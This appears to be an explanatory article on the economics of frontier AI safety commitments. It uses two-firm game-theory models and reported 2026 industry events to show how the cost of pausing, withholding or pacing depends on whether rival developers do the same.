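# How the Cost of an AI Safety Commitment Depends on What Competitors Do

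## Safety commitments and what it costs to keep them

An AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to limit what it does with its models until it has the means to keep them safe. The company may promise not to train stronger models before certain safeguards exist, to keep a finished model off the market, or to let outsiders inspect its work. Keeping such promises costs money, and people in the industry often argue that the cost is large when competitors carry on and close to nothing when competitors hold back too. That argument now affects what AI companies are willing to promise and what they ask of governments.

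### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They currently include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Senior people from all four signed a joint statement in 2026 on the speed of AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Regulators need a more precise definition and have based theirs on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and in the United States Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These thresholds measure the computation used to train a model rather than its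 abilities, and a company outside the leading group can still take customers from one inside it. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Much of the content of these frameworks consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then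 commitments", which require a company to respond in a certain way if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. Amazon, for instance, sets thresholds for the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for the automation of AI research.

Many of these measures are voluntary, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, but companies can still rewrite their own policies. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, partly because rivals were "blazing ahead", in the words of an Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor.

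### Pause, withholding and pacing

A pause means stopping or postponing the training of a more capable model. Anthropic had planned to begin the first main stage of building its next model, called pre-training, in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay this stage by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security first, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

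Withholding means keeping a finished model from general release, wholly or in part. Anthropic is again a clear example. By the end of that November, it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, though it could still use them internally.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. In Anthropic's version, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, each faster than the last.

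People in the industry use "pause" more broadly than the definition above. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", by which he means a halt to the whole enterprise. One company that starts one training run six weeks late has paused in the narrower sense, and Amodei would call that a step toward pacing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a formal model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), enough short pauses amount to pacing. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between zero and one at every moment, where zero is a pause and one is racing. When one firm is ahead and both are pacing, the leader races until it is a chosen distance above what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

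### The kinds of cost

Most of the figures here come from Anthropic because it had to publish a prospectus, a document for investors that describes what could hurt the business, before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Lawyers write the risk sections of a prospectus to forestall lawsuits. These sections are good evidence of what a company thinks might happen but poor evidence of how much it would lose.

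Delayed revenue is the most obvious cost. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter that the prospectus covers, Yeni Şafak reported. If a developer released nothing new for half a year, many customers would keep paying for the older model, so it would lose less than that share of its sales. But it would then have to sell its new model while prices were falling. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. The cost of delay depends only partly on rivals, because the new spending that a better model would attract arrives late whatever they do, but competition from them affects the price the developer can charge by then.

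A company that keeps a safety commitment can also lose customers to its rivals. Economists use the term business stealing for revenue that a better product takes from competitors, as opposed to revenue from new demand. In September, Fortune (2026) described two leading companies as competing to look careful about safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors without similar constraints. Fudenberg and Koh include the effect in their model, where a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. This cost depends entirely on rivals, because customers can leave for a better model only if a rival has released one.

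Anthropic must pay for its computing capacity whatever its rivals do, even if a pause leaves some of it idle. Since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of business conditions. (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, puts the total near $800 billion. The figures are consistent, because the smaller one would nearly double if it included cancellable and planned contracts.) One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Revenue, however, depends on usage, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the main risks in the filing. But a pause wastes only the capacity for which the company finds no other use, and machines that are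 not training a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments.

Staff are easier to redeploy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic used its six weeks to move technical employees to security, safety and alignment, the work of making a model's behavior accord with human values. Anthropic loses the capability research those people would otherwise have done, whether or not rivals make the same choice. The security work partly offsets that loss. Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a company with trade secrets would want many of those fixed anyway.

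The last groups to consider are investors and recruits. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised readers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, makes the broader point that the capital behind the industry "bets on speed". Investors' displeasure at a delay therefore depends on rivals to the extent that shareholders can move their money to a faster competitor, but not to the extent that they have priced the whole sector on speed. Markets did not obviously punish Anthropic's delay, since its shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading in a stock less than two weeks old proves little.

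A safety commitment can help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. He gives no figures and is not a neutral source. If he is right, a company stands out to recruits for its caution only while its rivals lack it, so rivals who match a commitment reduce this benefit as well as the commitment's costs.

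### What a cost ranking is for

A cost ranking orders a company's commitments by how much each takes to keep, to help judge which ones the company is most likely to break. A legislator can use it to decide what to write into law first, and an outside evaluator can use it to decide where to look hardest. It does not measure how much good each commitment does, and one that takes little to keep may do very little.

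Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* contrasts the pledge that could have stopped a release, which Anthropic removed, with the public goals that replaced it, against which the company will grade itself. A company can also fall short of a costly promise without withdrawing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that the evaluators got in but the companies have not kept the full promise, because protecting intellectual property made it expensive and annoying. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a certain threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

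Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have added with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability.

Whoever makes such a list has to estimate the costs before seeing which promises failed. Otherwise "costly" just comes to mean "broken", and the ranking predicts nothing. A company also weighs the cost of keeping a promise against the cost of breaking it. Williams and Freund make this point about the old pause pledge, which raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A company may therefore keep a costly promise that the public is watching longer than a less costly one that nobody checks.

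### The argument in four steps

If costs depend on rivals, so may the ranking. The argument runs as follows.

1. Most of the cost of holding back is business lost to rivals.
2. That loss vanishes if rivals hold back too.
3. So the cost of a commitment is low under collective adherence, that is, when all relevant developers keep it.
4. So a ranking of commitments by cost must state what it assumes about rivals.

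This claim is often made alongside another, about how much good a pause does when only one developer pauses. Anthropic wrote in its revised policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others moved forward, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The four steps cover only what a pause costs the company, and a ruinous pause could still be worth it, while an inexpensive one could do no good.

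Premise 1 is about proportions, but the people who assert it seldom give any. The signatories of the 2026 staff statement wrote that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. *Who Can Say No?* describes a lone pauser as risking years of work and its place at the frontier, but the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive costs. thezvi had read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, outside evaluators aside, the company would not pace the frontier on its own, but Anthropic postponed a training run before the end of the year without a promise from anyone to do the same. *What developers lost by holding back alone in 2026* tests this premise.

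Amodei (2026) states premise 2 most clearly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the one on the delay. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Advantage is relative, so two companies that each lose a quarter's new sales keep the same advantage over one another. *What a pause still costs when every developer joins* covers the remaining costs, and *How many rivals must match, and how likely they are to* covers which rivals have to hold back before the loss goes away.

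Step 3 follows from the premises only if "low" means low by comparison. If B is the business lost to rivals and R is every other cost, a developer that holds back alone pays B + R, its unmatched cost. If all relevant rivals join, it pays R, its matched cost. If the unmatched cost is $10 billion and B is nine tenths of it, the matched cost is $1 billion, which is much lower but still a lot of money. The section on joint pauses also tests this step. Developers may not all keep the commitment, since a company whose rivals hold back may earn more by breaking it. The sections on competitor clauses, verification and the Frontier Model Forum deal with that problem.

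Anthropic's waiting period is weak evidence for this step of the argument. The company imposed 14 days on itself, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in an essay about legislation for the whole industry. A longer wait when everyone must wait fits the argument, but the 14 days could also be shorter because they are a trial run. Lotz describes them as experimental.

Step 4 assumes less than the earlier steps, only that rivals' conduct changes the cost of some commitments more than others. With invented figures, the pause above costs $10 billion if a company pauses alone and $1 billion if its rivals match it, while a pledge to keep a fixed number of engineers on safety work costs $2 billion either way. The pause is the more expensive commitment if rivals carry on, but the staffing pledge is more expensive if they pause too, so the ranking depends on what rivals do. *Ranking commitments by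 cost when rivals' conduct is uncertain* explains how to build a ranking when nobody knows which of the two situations will hold.

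## Holding back alone, together, or while rivals hold back

The invented figures above, $10 billion for pausing alone and $1 billion for pausing together, both compare pausing with everyone carrying on. A company that expects its rivals to pause chooses between joining them and carrying on alone. Joining them can mean giving up a lot of money, even if a joint pause costs the company very little compared with everyone carrying on. "The cost of a pause" can therefore mean at least three amounts, and a model with two firms is enough to distinguish them.

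### A pause in a two-firm model

Fudenberg and Koh give each firm in their model this rate of profit:

profit = exp(αA − βB)

Here A is the firm's own capability, B is its rival's, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. α sets how quickly a firm's profit rises as its own models improve, and β sets how quickly profit falls as the rival's models improve. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both are positive and α is larger, so two firms that advance by the same amount both earn more. A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and a pausing firm gains none.

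Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in their illustrations. Suppose two firms start at capability zero, where each earns 1, and each then races or pauses for 0.1 units of time. This length was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If both race, both reach capability 0.1 and each earns exp(0.2 − 0.1) = 1.105. If one pauses alone, it stays at zero while its rival reaches 0.1, so it earns exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and the rival earns exp(0.2) = 1.221. If both pause, both still earn 1. The last column repeats the calculation with β = 1.9, where a rival's progress hurts a firm almost as much as its own progress helps.

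| The firm | Its rival | Firm's profit, β = 1 | Firm's profit, β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 1.105 | 1.010 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.905 | 0.827 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Races | Pauses | 1.221 | 1.221 |

Each of the three costs is the difference between two outcomes. The percentages for the unmatched and matched costs are relative to what the firm earns when both race, while the percentage for the gain from breaking ranks is relative to what it earns when both pause.

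| Quantity | Comparison | β = 1 | β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched cost | Pausing alone against both racing | 0.200 (18%) | 0.183 (18%) |
| Matched cost | Both pausing against both racing | 0.105 (9.5%) | 0.010 (1%) |
| Gain from breaking ranks | Racing against a pauser, over both pausing | 0.221 (22%) | 0.221 (22%) |

A rival that matches the pause cuts its cost roughly in half when β = 1 and removes nearly all of it when β = 1.9. The losses do not fade after the pause ends, because neither firm can move faster than racing speed. A firm that falls 0.1 behind a racing rival never catches up, and its profit stays 18 percent below what it would have been.

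### When matching makes a pause nearly free

The same comparison works for any values of α and β. If a pause lasts d units of time, a firm earns exp((α − β)d) when both race, exp(−βd) when it pauses alone, and 1 when both pause. Pausing alone therefore leaves it with exp(−αd) of its racing profit, and pausing together leaves it with exp(−(α − β)d). When d is short, the loss is about αd for the lone pause and (α − β)d for the matched one. Dividing the matched loss by the unmatched loss gives

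matched cost ÷ unmatched cost ≈ 1 − β/α

The length of the pause drops out, leaving β/α, which is roughly the share of a lone pauser's loss that comes from business stealing. A matched pause is nearly free only if β is close to α, meaning that progress mostly moves business from one firm to another and adds little to what the two earn together. People in the industry who say that most of the cost of holding back is business lost to rivals are in effect claiming that β/α is close to one. In the $10 billion example, where rivals took nine tenths of the loss, β would be about 1.8 if α were 2.

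In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize of fixed size. The earlier a lab develops AI that surpasses human experts, the more likely it is to win. If all three labs arrive a month later, one of them still wins the prize, and each loses only 0.25 percent of its expected value, the monthly rate at which the labs discount later income. If only one lab arrives a month later, its chance of winning also falls, and it loses 2.75 percent, eleven times as much. Much of this result follows from Gan's assumptions that the prize is the same size whenever it arrives and that the labs earn nothing from customers along the way. He also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and he calls the calibration illustrative.

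Customer usage data give some idea of β. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies businesses that pay for models by the amount of text they process, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took demand from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models on OpenRouter. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a lot of use without any immediate drop in the use of other models. An earlier analysis by Fradkin (2025), which the joint paper replaces, found more varied effects, with some releases mostly attracting new users and others drawing use away from competing models.

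If these releases are typical, a rival's new model does a developer little immediate harm, and β is well below α. Developers who paused together would then still lose most of what each would lose by pausing alone, because most of the loss is new business that nobody would win during a joint pause. That would weaken the argument that a pause costs little when rivals match it.

The data may understate business stealing. Demirer and colleagues looked only at use through direct connections to models, not at subscriptions to products like ChatGPT. Measuring immediate substitution also leaves out customers lost later. A company that has not yet built anything on AI will probably choose among the best models available when it starts, so a developer that is pausing then would miss out on its business. Most firms that use several models send more than 90 percent of their use to one of them, so that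 choice could matter for a long time.

Shares of the whole market also changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the ten leading models in December had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier. Shares can change this fast even if no customers leave their current developer, as long as new demand keeps going to new models. But a developer that paused would lose that new demand to its rivals.

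β probably also differs between uses, so no single value describes the whole industry. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers rely on models close to the frontier, while people use much weaker models for role-play and translation. A developer that earns most of its money from programmers stands to lose more from a rival's better model than one that sells translation. The same joint pause could therefore cost one participant much more than another.

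### The gain from breaking ranks

The matched cost compares two situations that no company can choose between by itself. A company decides only its own conduct, so what matters to it is how much it would gain by racing, given what its rival is doing. In the two-firm model with β = 1, a firm that pauses gives up 0.200 if its rival is racing and 0.221 if its rival is pausing. The rival's restraint lowers the cost of pausing when measured against both firms racing, but it slightly raises what the firm could gain by resuming.

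Racing multiplies a firm's profit by exp(αd), or 1.221, whatever the rival does. This multiplier depends on α but not on β. Raising β from 1 to 1.9 therefore leaves the gain from breaking a pause at 22 percent, even though it cuts the cost of a pause that both firms keep from 9.5 percent to 1 percent. A pause that costs almost nothing if everyone keeps it can be just as tempting to break as an expensive one.

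The same is true in Gan's model. Only the gaps between the labs' arrival dates affect the contest, so a month's head start is worth 2.75 percent to a lab whether the others are all racing or all slowing down. Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to a common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether a joint pause lasts depends on how each company ranks the four combinations of racing and holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. They therefore need something to stop them from breaking a joint pause. In an assurance game, each company prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so each only needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back.

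If the payoffs include only profits, the two-firm table is what game theorists call Deadlock, rather than either game. Each firm earns more by racing whatever its rival does, and both earn more when both race (1.105) than when both pause (1.000), so neither has any reason to want a joint pause. The payoffs follow this order whenever α is larger than β.

A joint pause becomes attractive if racing does harm that both firms bear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm is the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk depends only on how far the more capable firm has gone, so one racing firm is enough to expose both. To see the effect in the table, suppose each firm loses some share of its expected profit if either races. The shares below are invented, and β is 1 again.

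| Outcome for the firm | No shared loss | 14% shared loss | 25% shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival pauses | 1.221 | 1.050 | 0.916 |
| Pauses with its rival | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Races with its rival | 1.105 | 0.950 | 0.829 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0.905 | 0.778 | 0.679 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

Once the shared loss passes 9.5 percent, the matched cost, both firms prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Once it passes 18 percent, the unmatched cost, neither firm gains by racing while the other pauses, and the game becomes an assurance game. A joint pause benefits both firms when the harm it prevents exceeds the matched cost, but it holds by itself only when that harm exceeds the unmatched cost.

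With β = 1.9, the two points are 1 percent and 18 percent, so the prisoner's dilemma covers almost the whole range below 18 percent. If progress mainly moves business between firms, each firm therefore loses little from a joint pause, and both want one even if it reduces risk only slightly. But the risk must be much higher before they can trust each other to keep the pause.

A penalty can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the middle column, a firm that breaks a joint pause gains 0.050, so a fine larger than that would remove the incentive to break it. A rival that noticed at once and resumed racing would have much the same effect, because the firm that broke the pause would soon earn 0.950. This depends on how quickly rivals can detect a breach.

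Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had described both kinds of behavior two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model where a firm that stops cannot start again. When risk is low relative to profits, a firm in the model prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Even an assurance game can end in a race. In the right-hand column, a firm that pauses gains 0.084 over racing if its rival pauses too, but loses 0.150 if the rival races. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to pause. In the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh study a related doubt, with each firm suspecting that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium of their model (every combination of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone) is a race that ends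 in disaster.

A high risk does not guarantee an assurance game either, because it matters how much of the risk one company creates by itself. In Gan's model, each of three labs contributes a third of the danger. Gan starts from a 75 percent chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, and his labs still race. They would all be better off under a common pace, but a lab that speeds up alone adds only its own third to the risk and keeps all the benefit of the head start. The same can happen in the two-firm table. If a lone racer causes half of the 25 percent loss, it earns 1.069 against a pausing rival, more than the 1.000 from a joint pause, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

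Other writers object that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out such harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). It attributes to supporters of racing a payoff table in which racing is each side's best choice. The paper replies that racing carries risks the table omits, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. If all of this is right, racing is not in a competitor's own interest. The claim about opponents is especially important because, in a strict prisoner's dilemma, the rival races whatever the other side does.

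### How the people involved describe it

Journalists and people at the companies usually call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, described "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. The staff statement, which more than 1,200 people had signed by then, also makes the point about slowing alone.

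Both points are also true of an assurance game. A joint pause beats a joint race, and pausing alone is the worst outcome, in both the 14 percent and 25 percent columns. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh report in their July paper. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, and added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

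If both men meant what they said, their companies were in an assurance game and the main problem was confidence in their rivals. Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he was less sure of his rivals than of himself. But such statements can't show which game the companies were in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to make them. In the two-firm table, it earns 1.221 instead of 1.105 if it persuades its rival to pause and then carries on itself.

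By September the companies were saying it more firmly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, but he now considered the situation "totally different". In the table's terms, he had come to believe the shared loss was larger. A larger shared loss moves a company from Deadlock toward the two games in which it wants a joint pause, though he did not say whether the loss was large enough for him to keep to a pause that others might break.

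The companies' offers to act alone are better evidence. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, noted that the industry's proposals for slowing down relied on mutual collaboration and some government regulation. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to outside evaluators but left limits on the speed of progress to an agreement among the leading labs, with governments' help. A company worried about falling behind if it held back alone would divide its promises this way, since it would lose much less ground to rivals by admitting evaluators than by training more slowly.

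*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people act in such a race when money is at stake. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice paid more at once and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Neither preregistered prediction was confirmed, so this pattern comes from exploratory analysis of 338 players. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster would hit every developer.

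Still, many players adjusted to what their opponent did, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought racing was always best. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. In their main simulation, always choosing Unsafe prevailed when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 90 percent, the most successful players began with Safe and then responded to their opponent's last move, so restraint became more common but still depended on the other side's restraint.

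### Limits of the two-firm model

The percentages in the tables come from invented parameters and are not estimates of what any company would lose. Fudenberg and Koh chose the exponential form because it keeps the analysis simple, but it also means that a pause of a given length costs a leader and a laggard the same share of profit. A real developer might lose much more by giving up first place than by falling from fourth to fifth. The model also has only two firms, while a company with several rivals may see some of them pause and others race.

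Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the cost of development, so a firm in their model saves nothing by pausing. If racing cost each firm between 0.105 and 0.200 on the scale of the first table, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma even without any risk of disaster, because both would prefer a joint pause but each would gain by breaking it. A β larger than α, which Fudenberg and Koh rule out, would also create this dilemma. It would describe an industry in which new models set off price cuts that cost the companies more than the models earn. Development costs may matter little in the short run for developers that have already committed to pay for their chips, because pausing would save them much less than the full cost of training.

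The assumption that a firm never makes up lost ground probably overstates the cost of a short pause. Gan allows for some catching up, because a lab's computing power keeps growing while it holds back, and the lab can do later research faster. In his calibration, a lab that cuts the share of computing power it spends on research from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Anthropic postponed a training run with no promise from its rivals, which also fits poorly with the tables, where pausing alone is the worst outcome in every column. Either a lone pause of a few weeks costs much less than the model implies, or the company gained something that the profit function leaves out.

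## What a pause still costs when every developer joins

Amodei may well be right to expect, in his September essay, that coordinated pacing would preserve both the developers' commercial advantage and the United States' lead in AI, but a company can keep its position and still earn less than it would have if everyone had carried on.

The delay he has in mind is also much longer than the pauses of 2026. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The labs in Gan's model discount later income by about 3 percent a year, so a joint delay of that length would reduce the value of the prize by about 3 to 6 percent. At 10 percent a year, which is probably closer to what investors in a risky company would want, a one-year delay reduces it by nearly 10 percent.

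### Costs that remain when rivals match

If rivals match a pause, a developer delays its sales instead of losing them to a competitor. Suppose its new models bring in $12 billion a year, and every developer releases everything three months late. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the delay reduces the value of each year's sales by 2.5 percent, or $300 million. The loss recurs because every later model comes late too. If sales stay at $12 billion a year indefinitely, the losses add up to $3 billion in today's money, which is three months of sales. If sales would have grown by 5 percent a year, the total loss doubles to $6 billion, because the growth also starts three months late. The company would recover part of this by selling its older models for longer.

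Computing capacity also loses value during a pause. A company that writes off a server over five years loses a twentieth of its price in three months, and still owes interest on any loan used to buy it. Other work for the machines may be harder to find in a joint pause. A developer that pauses alone can rent spare machines to rivals that are still training, much as Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI. If every developer pauses, they all have spare machines at once and none of them needs more for training.

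The cost also depends on whether a company is ahead or behind when the slowdown starts. In the two-firm model from the previous section, with α = 2 and β = 1, a leader with a capability of 0.1 earns 1.221 and a follower with a capability of zero earns 0.905. A freeze on all training keeps both firms at those profits. A ceiling on capability, set at the leader's level, lets the follower catch up, and each firm then earns 1.105. Even though both firms comply with the agreement, the leader's profit falls by 9.5 percent and the follower's rises by 22 percent.

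A leader should therefore prefer a freeze, and a follower should prefer a ceiling. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, a freeze would hurt those two the least and could deny Google DeepMind or Meta a chance to overtake them.

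### Who pays when the developers do not

Buyers also lose from a joint delay, though developers' accounts don't show that loss. Suppose a better model would save a law firm $3 million a year and cost it $1 million a year. If every developer releases its models six months late, the law firm loses $1 million in net savings. The developer loses $500,000 in revenue but saves what it would have spent serving the firm. If only one developer is late, the law firm can buy a similar model from a rival and loses much less. When competitors match a pause, part of its cost therefore shifts from the developer to its customers.

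A pause would make some patients wait longer for treatment. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He accepts that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, and he argues for a middle way between that and building it recklessly. If he is right about medicine, a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths, and no company would bear that loss. The same delay might also protect those patients from a disaster, so their losses alone do not show that pacing is a mistake.

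A pause could also keep prices higher. New models give developers a reason to cut the price of old ones, and a joint pause would remove some of that pressure. Sellers would gain what buyers lost through higher prices. But a pause could instead lower prices, because companies whose models stop improving may compete harder on price, and open models could catch up with the paused models if their developers stayed outside the agreement.

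Several critics think pacing would mainly protect established companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that racing forces developers to spend enormous sums, and that pacing would let them trim their investments without worrying that a hungrier competitor would overtake them. It argues that the public would pay for this arrangement, and it compares Amodei's plan for evaluators inside each company with the published rates of American railroads, which made it hard for members of a railroad cartel to undercut one another secretly.

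Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the race, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its competitors more than Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back the country's AI with "regulatory monopolies".

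Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit. The main reply is that the rules would fall on the leading companies, and Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to lighten the burden on smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. The American Conservative cites a precedent for exempting small firms. During the Great Depression, General Electric president Gerard Swope proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. An exemption for small companies ends when a company reaches the frontier, so a newcomer would face the full burden just as it began to threaten the leaders.

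A low matched cost cannot settle this dispute, because an agreement to protect profits and an agreement to prevent a disaster would both cost their members little. The agreement's terms are better evidence. A cartel of leaders would much prefer a freeze that locked in the current ranking of developers to a ceiling that let followers catch up. It would also matter whether the companies spent what they saved on safety work.

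### When a joint slowdown pays for itself

A slowdown would save developers some of the expense of training and reduce the risk of a disaster that destroys their business. If these benefits exceed the costs of slowing down, developers gain even if prices do not rise. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how large the risk must be for a slowdown to be profitable.

The model has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 (no progress) and 1 (the speed of a racing firm). The shared disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. It continues during a pause until safety research catches up with existing AI models. Two firms that both start at the threshold can avoid all risk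 by advancing together at speed g. This is what pacing means in the model.

If both race, the hazard may change as they pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, λ, as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much. With r for the rate at which firms discount later income, two tied firms on the threshold can compare:

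value of pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

value of racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

The values of racing and pacing are both multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time. Profits grow at the rate α − β under racing but only g(α − β) under pacing. However, the hazard λ lowers the value of racing in the same way as a higher discount rate, because the firm may not survive to collect its later profits. Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by slowing down.

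One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing together is worth 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.400 and racing together is worth 1 ÷ 2.9 = 0.345, so each firm gains 16 percent if both slow down, and the matched cost is negative. The table gives the matched cost at other hazards, as a percentage of the value of racing together.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Matched cost | What can be an equilibrium |
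|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 20% | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.400 | 12% | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | −16% | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | −40% | Pacing only |

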